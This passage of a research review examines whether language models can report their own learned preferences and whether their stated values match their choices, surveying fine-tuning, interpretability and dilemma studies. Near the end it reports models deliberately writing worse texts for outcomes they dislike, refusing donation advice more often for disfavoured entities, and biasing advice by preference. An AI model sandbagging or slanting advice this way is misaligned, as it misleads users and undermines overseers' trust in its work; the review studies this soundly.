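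There is some evidence that training a model on answers can affect what it says about those answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" without having been trained on them. However, the test restricted its answers to the 50 assigned words. The model may have just repeated the word it had learned to give after that prompt, which takes no knowledge of its own behavior.

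*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first, *privileged access*, requires the report to depend on something inside the model that the prompt alone doesn't reveal. The second, *second-order computation*, requires the model to represent its own processing. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, but we gain little by saying that it represents the temperature. Likewise, an internal signal could trigger an accurate sentence about the model's state without representing that state.

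They call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They think it addresses privileged access well because the weights were random and the contexts were separate. (An outsider could still estimate the weights by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them.) But in their view, the study doesn't settle whether the model's reports involve second-order computation, since the model might retrieve a stored fact about its preferences.

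Singh and colleagues tested other claims about introspection, such as whether models can detect when someone has altered their internal activity, but didn't run a new version of the fine-tuning experiment. Several open models confused such alterations with a prompt telling them to be obsessed with a topic. This is a good reason to distrust those earlier claims, but it isn't evidence about how GPT-4o reports Macbeth's weights.

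Lindsey takes a more favorable view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper cites an experiment in which training could only add one fixed pattern, a *steering vector*, to a model's internal activity. The model learned to seek risk and could still describe itself as risk-seeking, which Lindsey takes as a sign that such self-knowledge is partly introspective. But a pattern that makes a model favor risky options might also make it more likely to use words about risk. Morris and Plunkett raise this worry about a similar case, where adding a pattern for "bread" may lead a model to talk about bread even if it detects nothing about its own state.

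### Evidence from inside the models

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside Qwen3 for the cause of the reports. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are accurate and *grounded*, meaning that the process a report describes is the one that produces it. Their definition doesn't include the second-order condition.

The researchers removed the adapter from the 32-billion-parameter model a few layers at a time. The removals affected the version with accurate reports five or six layers earlier than the version with poor reports, so the accurate version seemed to store the characters' preferences in earlier layers. They suspect that preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use them.

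They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, while training only later layers gave correlations of about zero or below. The location of the preferences therefore affects whether the model can report them, and the number of trained parameters doesn't explain the difference.

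The next test compared how the 32-billion-parameter model made choices with how it produced reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of very small adapters, one pair for each new character. In each pair, one adapter was trained on top of the version of the model with accurate reports and the other on top of the version with poor ones. They then estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, and measured the similarity between the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the patterns had the same shape, and 0 that they were unrelated.

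The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for choosing and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reporting came back, then did the reverse. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

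This counts against the idea that accurate reports come entirely from a fact stored separately from the preference. If they did, the parts that drive the choices should contribute little to the reports. The evidence isn't conclusive, because with a similarity of 0.34 the mechanisms could still be largely separate. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so we can't conclude from a low score that a particular model's report is ungrounded.

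The comparison is also confounded, because every accurate reporter was built on the version with more training, which could have increased the similarity for some other reason. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version alone. Characters with more similar patterns got more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from just above zero to 0.38. They call this a "sign of life", which seems about right.

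Even a complete overlap wouldn't show that the model inspects its decisions. Choosing and reporting could both use one stored record of Macbeth's tastes, much as someone can use a shopping list both to shop and to tell you what they plan to buy. Reporting from that record would be a kind of recall. But if the record changed, the choices and the report would change with it, which is what a user asking for an exchange rate needs. For that user, whether the choices and the report share a source matters more than whether the model represents its own processing, though the latter matters for claims about machine self-awareness.

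The most direct test would be to change a preference inside the model and see whether its choices and reports change together. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, ran a similar test on much simpler quantities. They trained models, mainly a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to report internal values such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. After ordinary training on correct reports, the models did well on text they hadn't seen. But when the researchers overwrote the value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value. For late layers, except at the end of the text, they matched it no better than chance.

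Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also overwriting values during training and teaching the model to report the new value. A neuron's activity is very different from a preference about condos, so their result doesn't show that GPT-4o's reports have the same flaw. But it does mean that the rise to 0.74 after training on accurate reports isn't enough to show that the reports depend on the weights. Overwriting a learned weight would test that, but neither study of characters' preferences did so.

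### Why other self-reports can still be poor

The correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 contrast with GPT-5's inaccurate statements about medical errors, and with the correlation of 0.04 between models' self-descriptions and their behavior in *Strangers to Themselves*, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Plunkett and colleagues asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute in one specific choice. Yamin and colleagues asked what the costs of medical errors should be, and *Strangers to Themselves* asked how often a model behaves in a certain way.

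The models had also learned the characters' weights under unusually favorable conditions. Every example followed an exact formula with five attributes, and each character made only one kind of decision. Real training data would not include thousands of diagnoses that all weigh missed illnesses against false alarms in the same fixed ratio. Even so, most of the Qwen3 models failed to report the weights they had learned.

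The measures also differ. If a model overstates the weight of a missed illness fivefold, a comparison of ratios includes the whole error, but a correlation of weights can still be high because the model correctly ranks the missed illness first.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied weights that nobody had instilled, using models from 2025, and got results between these extremes. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B chose between two drugs, two policies or two software tools, and named the attribute that mattered most in each choice. The options had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, each rated low, medium or high. The researchers fitted a logit model to a separate set of each language model's choices and used it to work out which attribute should have contributed most to each decision.

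The attribute a model named matched the fitted one 61 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 37 percent when GPT-5-nano chose software without extended reasoning to 85 percent when GPT-5-mini chose policies with extended reasoning. Asking the models to score every attribute in a fresh context gave almost the same overall rate. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

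The 61 percent match rate probably understates the models' self-knowledge. The fitted weights predicted the model's choice only 80 percent of the time. When the prediction was wrong, the attribute identified from the weights favored an option the model hadn't chosen, so a model that named a reason for its own choice couldn't match. If the models always named an attribute that favored their choice, they matched in about 76 percent of the correctly predicted cases.

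Naming the most important attribute is also easier than giving an exchange rate, because it requires knowing only the order of the attributes' contributions. But when safety and efficacy contribute almost equally, naming the wrong one counts as a complete miss, even though the implied rate may be nearly right.

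## How often do stated value rankings and choices in dilemmas disagree?

Most studies that compare models' stated values with their choices use rankings, which show the order of the values but not the exchange rates between them. If a model stated that privacy matters ten times as much as creativity, but treated it as only slightly more important in its choices, the two rankings would still agree.

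Values such as privacy also have no natural unit. A dilemma puts a particular amount at stake, such as one leaked address or a million medical records. Privacy can therefore rank high because the model gives it a lot of weight or because the dilemmas put a lot of it at risk. The question "privacy or care?" doesn't specify how much of either is at stake.

### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

Chiu and colleagues took their sixteen values from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. They call their method LitmusValues and their set of dilemmas AIRiskDilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values that support each action. When a model picks an action, its choice counts as wins for the values that support that action over the values that support the other. The values are then ranked by the Elo ratings calculated from these wins.

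They compared this ranking with the stated one for only two models. The rank correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. Under the rank correlation formula, a 13-place gap in one value lowers the result by about 0.25, so privacy accounts for a good part of the disagreement. But GPT-4o's correlation would still be close to zero without that gap.

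Two unrelated rankings of sixteen values will usually have a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5, so these results are what we would expect if the models' stated rankings were unrelated to their choices. The results don't show that the models choose the opposite of what they state.

Chiu and colleagues also found that the rankings from dilemmas were more consistent than the stated ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices and 0.550 for its statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. They conclude that choices are the more reliable measure. However, the score for statements compares five wordings of a question, while the score for choices compares five subject areas, such as healthcare and education. A model could be consistent across subject areas and still be sensitive to a dilemma's wording.

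The ranking in the dilemmas also depends on who is affected. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. The question about stated values doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake, so no single answer could match both rankings.

### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Mahajan and colleagues extended the comparison to 24 models and varied the answers that each test allowed. The option to answer "equal" or "depends" made a large difference:

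| Stated question | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded choice | Forced choice | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded choice | Expanded choice | Near zero or negative for many models |

They attribute the rise to the expanded choice filtering out comparisons in which the model has no strong preference, whereas a forced choice turns these into arbitrary wins and losses that scramble the stated ranking. This is plausible, and a comparison across models gives it some support. Among the 16 models with a score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, the more capable ones had higher correlations when only the stated question was expanded (0.58, p = 0.02). There was no such relationship when both tests forced a choice.

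The wording seems to have changed along with the options, though. The forced baseline follows Chiu and colleagues, who asked questions such as which value is "more important to uphold". The expanded questions ask which value should take priority when the two are in tension, which is closer to what a dilemma presents. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the new wording without the extra options.

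Models differed greatly in how often they chose the neutral options. On the questions about stated values, between 48.2 and 100 percent of a model's answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked an action, Gemma 3 4B called the actions equal about 70 percent of the time, and versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model were neutral in nearly every case.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values, and left out models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 stated questions. If 48 percent of the answers are neutral, about 78 decisive ones remain per value, which is plenty. If 98 percent are neutral, three remain. A value that wins its only decisive comparison has a perfect win rate, so it outranks one that wins 50 out of 60. Dropping neutral answers also leaves fewer usable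 dilemma choices, so the low correlations in the last row of the table may be weak evidence about the models' values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary when so few decisive answers remain.

Dropping neutral answers can also raise the measured rate of disagreement. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 stated answers, of which 600 are neutral, and its choices contradict 100 of the other 400. The disagreement rate is 25 percent if neutral answers are dropped and 10 percent if they are kept. A neutral answer can also be accurate. If a model answers that the priority between privacy and care depends on the case, then picks privacy in one dilemma and care in another, its choices match its answer, and dropping that answer removes a case of agreement.

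"Depends" is harder to accept as an answer to a dilemma than to a question about abstract values. A system that finds a colleague overstating a drug's results has to report it or not, and doing nothing means choosing not to report it. It therefore makes sense to allow neutral answers about abstract values but force a decision in the dilemmas. This combination also gave the highest agreement between stated rankings and choices.

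Two-option dilemmas may give models too few choices. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a "reframed" option to 307 dilemmas, about half of them adapted from AIRiskDilemmas. On average, 15 models chose one of the added options 41 percent of the time when people had written them and 82 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose one about 60 percent of the time in both cases. The human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole difference between the models' rates. The extra options also changed which values the models' choices favored, in some cases by more than eight percentage points for a single value. A ranking inferred from two-option dilemmas therefore depends partly on which options the designers left out.

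### Telling a model its own ranking

If a model's choices don't follow its stated ranking, one remedy is to remind it of the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking, with definitions, into the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). They told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher.

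This did not reliably help. A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but many others got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently.

Earlier work had been more encouraging. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConflictScope, which also generates scenarios that set values against each other. Nottingham quotes its finding that a detailed ranking in the system prompt improved agreement with a target ranking by 14 percent. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the gain was about 23 percent for a set of three values but only about 4 percent for a set of six. They see their own result for sixteen values as continuing that trend. They also report ConflictScope's finding that models moved away from "protective" values and towards "personal" ones when they were not forced to choose between two options.

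The scoring may miss some successful steering, because even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would not necessarily get a correlation of 1. A steered model has to infer which values support each action, and its inferences may differ from the labels that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned. Most actions also have several labels, so a low-ranked value gains a win whenever it appears beside a high-ranked one.

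### Is there a stable order to compare?

All these comparisons assume that a model's choices form a ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as disloyalty and physical harm. The researchers tested each model on six sets of short descriptions, each in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

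A ranking must be *transitive*, meaning that if a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. The majority choices formed a single order in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 sets was the model at least 90 percent likely to follow its order on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single order in 10 of its 12 sets.

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure as weak and unstable, but 60 percent is far above chance. Seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, the results would form a consistent order only about once in 400 tries. The instability is a more serious problem, because reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of the 30 comparisons. For one set, Grok's ranking was almost reversed.

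When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent and very similar order, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order did not match the order in any individual set. The researchers call this an artifact of averaging. That may be too harsh, since averaging also cancels out position bias, and an exact match is a strict test when seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways. But their concern is a fair one for LitmusValues, which pools thousands of dilemmas into one ranking per model. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less stable than in ordinary use.

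### Counting contradictions

Gu and colleagues come closer than a correlation between rankings to measuring how often choices contradict statements, because they test one principle at a time. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paraphrased each one ten times. They measure the stated preference as p, the share of answers that endorse a principle, and the revealed preference as q, the share of choices in short scenarios that follow it. The abstract mentions four models, but the paper lists three and reports results for two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because about 84 percent of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the prompts demanded a choice.

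The simpler of their two measures is the absolute difference between p and q, which averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly the stated shares predict the choices:

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is larger for the same gap when the stated answers were nearly unanimous. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 gives 0.34, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives 0.51. The average divergence was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. The divergence can't support that, because it is calculated from the same two shares as the simple difference and contains no information about reasoning. The published figures also need checking, because Gemini has an absolute difference of 0.312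 and a divergence of zero for one question about risk, which the definitions don't allow.

Neither average measures how often the preferred option changed. After a shift of 0.37, a principle is still ahead if its support fell from 100 to 63 percent, but not if it fell from 60 to 23 percent. The results for individual questions give a minimum. A model's stated principle starts with at least half the answers, so a shift of more than 0.5 must put the other principle ahead. Each model had a shift that large on 4 of the 23 questions. The true number of reversals is probably higher, since smaller shifts can also change which principle is ahead.

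Some of these changes are not contradictions, because the scenario alters the question. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation, but someone who requires at least three lives saved for each life taken would give all three answers. The choices place GPT-4.1's exchange rate between 2.5 and 5 lives saved per life taken, which the yes-or-no question could not have revealed.

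Nottingham also objects to a general question about whether *people* put looks above money when choosing a partner. The matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000, and asks whom he likes, but a belief about people in general doesn't commit anyone to a choice on Peter's behalf. She also objects to treating a model's choice of "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias when the prompt forces it to pick one. The pairs of scenarios are better evidence than the general questions. When Peter became Kate and nothing else important changed, GPT-4.1 switched from the more attractive partner to the one with the higher income. Its stated reason was compatibility, with no mention of gender.

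Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured how often models' stated values and choices conflict. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics to create settings such as work in India, then tested 56 values in each setting, giving 7,392 cases. In each case, a model stated whether it agreed with the value, then separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 percent of cases, depending on the model.

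The agreement looks poor, however, on the measure that Shen and colleagues emphasize, the *F1 score*, which is 1 when the "disagree" answers in the two tests coincide perfectly and 0 when they never do. The averages ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The two measures differ so much because models agree with most values, and the F1 score ignores cases where both answers are "agree". For GPT-4o-mini, the published counts and score imply that its actions contradicted about 7 percent of its "agree" statements and about half of its "disagree" statements, though this is a rough calculation because the score is an average over groups of cases. The model's answers about which values it rejects are therefore much less reliable than one would expect from the overall figure of 15 percent.

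If nearly everyone would act the same way in a situation, a model's choice there is weak evidence of its own priorities. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) therefore compared self-reports with behavior only in scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed on what to do. Across 25 models, the self-reports predicted behavior poorly. The study measured personality traits, not value rankings, but researchers could select dilemmas the same way.

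### Asking about the action itself

The disagreement shrinks when both questions concern the same action. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models rate each possible action in a situation separately, then choose between the actions, presented in both orders. They used 5,144 situations from four sources, including the 3,000 in AIRiskDilemmas. Of 35 model configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers. The typical configuration chose the action it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time (about 74 percent on AIRiskDilemmas), with tied ratings counted as half. All 17 did better than chance on every source, and ten also passed the researchers' stricter checks for coverage and consistency.

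On the same dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had found almost no relationship between the priorities models stated and the priorities their choices revealed. The studies tested different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the gap comes from asking about a named value instead of a concrete action, more than from asking for a rating instead of a choice. This is a reason to estimate exchange rates by asking about specified amounts of two goods rather than asking which good matters more.

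Standard questionnaires about values are closer to the abstract end. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 40-item questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Across ten values, the questionnaire and choice profiles had an average correlation of 0.32. However, the models' choice profiles correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and the average human profile matched them just as closely. This agreement may have arisen because the actions written for the favored values were better advice, in which case the low correlation would partly reflect the quality of the options.

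A percentage from one of these studies therefore can't be applied to another. Contradictions in 15 percent of cases, a correlation of −0.3 and a correlation of 0.7 are all valid results, but they depend on whether the question names a value or an action, which answers it allows and how the researchers treat neutral answers. Results can also depend on who rates the behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-reports on a trait close to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings of behavior, but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. The safest general statement is that a model's forced-choice ranking of abstract values predicts its choices in dilemmas poorly, while its rating of a specific action predicts them moderately well.

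## Do stated or choice-inferred preferences better predict a model's later behaviour?

No published study seems to have established whether a model's stated or choice-inferred exchange rates better predict its later behaviour. Most studies test only one of the two predictors, often on decisions much like the questions used to measure it. They do show that a model's preferences can predict its advice very well while having little or no effect on the quality of its work.

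### What a fair test needs

Suppose an assistant that books flights says, when asked directly, that saving the traveler an hour is worth $30, but its choices between pairs of hypothetical flights imply $90. A researcher then has it search a booking site and buy a ticket. If the flight that is an hour shorter costs $60 more, the stated rate predicts that the assistant will buy the slower flight, and the choice-revealed rate predicts that it will buy the faster one. A price difference of $10 or $200 wouldn't show which rate predicts better, because both would predict the same purchase.

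The researcher can't use these purchases to calculate either rate, and the booking task shouldn't look like either of the original questions. If the test were another list of paired flights, the choice-revealed rate would have a head start. Imagine that half the variation in each set of weights comes from priorities that carry over to any setting, and the other half from quirks of the question format. New choices in the same format share those quirks, so the choice-revealed weights would correlate perfectly with the weights behind the new choices, and the stated weights would correlate at only 0.5. In a third format with its own quirks, both would correlate at 0.5. (Asking the assistant how much a traveler should pay to save an hour would favor the stated rate in the same way.)

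The researcher should also confirm that the behaviour can change at all, for example by instructing the model to change it. Stated and choice-inferred preferences should each predict the behaviour better than a baseline that contains no information about this particular model, such as another model's preferences. If nearly all models prefer the same things, one model's preferences will predict the behaviour of any other.

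*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) makes roughly this comparison, but for people's decisions rather than a model's. It collected both choices and written instructions from participants, and compared how well each let an AI agent decide on their behalf.

None of the experiments in earlier sections fully tests whether stated or choice-inferred preferences better predict later behaviour. Yamin and colleagues compared both predictors of medical decisions, but they scored the fitted costs on the same decisions used to fit them. The studies of hotel rooms and of lives in different countries have no stated rates to test. Plunkett and colleagues had both reported and learned weights for their invented characters, but they observed the models only in choices between two options.

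### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models from two companies for the UK AI Security Institute. The paper doesn't name the models, and it identifies the 72 entities in the experiment only as ones a user could donate money to.

To measure preferences, the researchers showed each model every pair of entities five times and asked which one had the more positive impact on the world. They turned the answers into Elo ratings. Separately, each model ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.91 or 0.92 for each of the five models.

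Both questions ask for a judgment about impact, so this is mainly evidence about stated preferences, even though one version uses forced choices. The researchers used only the ratings from pairs to predict behavior, so the study doesn't show which measure predicts it better. The two measures agree so closely that comparing them would have been difficult anyway.

The behavior tests ran as separate queries, to keep a model's first answer from priming its second. The results were:

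| Behavior | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a user's $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize goes to the entity | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The first result is impressive but not surprising, because the advice prompt is close to the preference prompt with a story about a lottery win added. In both, the model chooses between two names, and an entity's impact is an obvious reason to recommend donating to it. Dividing the $100,000 is a different format, and the correlation was lower in every model. However, the prompt for that task also included an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities, which nearly restates the preference question.

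Refusals are a better test, because refusing to answer is quite different from picking a name. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a valid answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when the less-preferred entities were involved. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. They cited the user's right to make a personal decision in 96 to 99 percent of refusals involving the entities they liked most, but in only 51 to 61 percent of those involving the entities they liked least, where they more often cited a duty to stay neutral. But if the less-preferred entities were also more controversial, controversy might have both lowered the ratings and caused the refusals.

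The reading test used yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the prize to a particular entity. Two models answered more accurately for entities they preferred, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to do worse for entities it preferred. The effects were tiny, which the rank correlation doesn't reflect because it ignores the size of differences. For the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most-preferred.

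On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers compared only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. They found no significant differences on 53 general-assistant tasks or 16 hacking challenges. They acknowledge that the experiment could have missed small effects. They had also picked hacking challenges that models usually solve, which left little room for a model to do better for an entity it preferred.

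### Preferred outcomes as incentives

For *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for tasks on which extra effort would measurably improve a model's work. They report in *do llms have desires*, a post about the study, that urging models to do their best did not raise scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. It did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese, so they used those four tasks.

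The researchers first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then told each model that if its essay (or other text) won a competition, the sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the outcomes.

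| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so it is consistent with no effect. The other comparisons show that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the difference. Larger differences in utility didn't produce a clear trend. At the largest differences, models wrote better for the preferred policy, but the researchers attribute this to the models deliberately writing poorly for policies they strongly disliked.

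Some readers of the post objected that a model could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the models had written differently under the same framing when the outcomes were harmful, and that they had rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first reply is weaker, because training might make a model write badly for a bioweapons project whether or not it believes the project exists.

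This experiment has an advantage over the advice test because its format differs from that of the original choices. But it tests only the choice-revealed predictor, and stated preferences might have failed just as badly. It also doesn't require a trade-off. A model could value one outcome ten times as much as another and still write every essay as well as its prompt encourages it to. The result is good evidence that these utilities don't work as incentives, but much weaker evidence about how the same model would divide a rescue budget.

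The post's conclusion that misaligned preferences found through paired choices are "likely not a safety concern" seems too strong. In the study by Slama and colleagues, preferences barely affected accuracy but were closely related to the advice users received. Biased advice can harm a user even when the model isn't trying any harder. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that models' persistence in an agent task depended on who would receive the resulting donation, so the quality of the finished text may not be the most sensitive measure of effort.

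### Stated interests when rooms have prices

Another way to test a preference is to put a price on satisfying it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, did this only for stated preferences. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, collected 300 answers from each, and wrote 20 letters on the topics each model mentioned most. For Claude Opus 4, these topics included consciousness.

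The letters filled one of four rooms in a virtual environment that the model explored through text commands. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move freely between the rooms and read any of the letters.

In some sessions, the rules changed after the model had read four letters. In the cost condition, it received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the room with its preferred topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the criticism room. Each table entry gives the average number of letters read per session over ten sessions, first from the preferred room and then from the criticism room.

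| Model | No prices | Preferred room costs more | Criticism pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Without prices, stated interests predicted what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read. They barely predicted what Sonnet 3.7 read, since it took 26 percent of its letters from the preferred room, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Opus 4 kept favoring its preferred topics under both sets of prices. When criticism paid more, it did so only barely, and both Sonnet models switched to criticism.

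These numbers don't give a reliable exchange rate between coins and topics. The coins had no stated use, so a model had no particular reason to save them or want more. Entry also bought access to a whole room rather than a single letter, which Sonnet 4 didn't seem to understand. In the reward condition, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with criticism, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

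The experiment also lacks the control with another model's preferences. Opus 4 might have been just as interested in the letters written for Sonnet 3.7, since most of the alternatives were drudgery or insults. This is a serious possibility because models can have similar preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models from ten companies choose between tasks that they then had to perform, and all twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. These choices affect the work the model has to do, which makes them a promising target for a fair test, but the study didn't measure stated preferences to compare with them.

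### From choice tests to games

Abels and colleagues come closest to testing whether a numerical rate carries over to a new setting. They compared rates from 15 choice tests with rates from three games for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Both sets of rates are choice-revealed, so the study doesn't test stated rates.

The battery included tasks such as dividing money with another person or paying to retire carbon emission permits. In the games, the model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. Each round, the model received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was its contribution to a shared project. In the collective-risk game, it was a contribution that reduced the chance of a loss for both players. In the common-pool game, it was the effort the model spent extracting a shared resource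 that could run out.

The researchers described the model's preferences in every setting with the same utility function, which apart from a fixed scale is

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E.

X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env measure the importance of money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. Ignoring inequality, one token for the partner is worth θ_a / (1 − θ_a) of the model's own tokens.

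In the battery, θ_a was about one half for all three models, which gives an exchange rate of about 1. In every game, θ_a was close to zero, so the models gave the partner's tokens almost no weight. The weight on the environment was also high in the battery and much lower in the games.

To illustrate that difference in the public goods game, suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner (invented numbers). At a rate of 1, the model values its partner's tokens as much as its own, so contributing a token is worth 1.4 of its own tokens and it should contribute all ten. At a rate of zero, contributing a token is worth only 0.6, so it should keep them all. In the experiment, Muse and Qwen earned a lot for themselves and little for their partners, while the battery had predicted a more even split. Across all three models and all three games, the battery's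 predictions underestimated how much the model would earn for itself. This was true even in the final round, where there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain it.

Rates from one game were a better guide to another game than rates from the battery were. The researchers also gave the language models personas with specified priorities, such as caring only about their own earnings. Across these personas, the weights on money and the environment generally agreed more closely between two games than between a game and the battery. A whole model fitted to one game, including its estimates of habits and lapses, usually predicted moves in another game at least as accurately as assuming perfect play on the persona's priorities.

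This may be the same head start as in the flight example. All three games had a partner, a fixed supply of tokens and choices from 0 to 10, and the prompts described their outcomes in similar terms. The battery shared few of these features. The researchers also used only one description of each game, so we don't know how far the models' selfishness depended on the wording. If they asked each model how many of its own tokens one of its partner's tokens was worth, they could use the same games to test whether this stated rate predicts the model's choices better than the rate from the battery.

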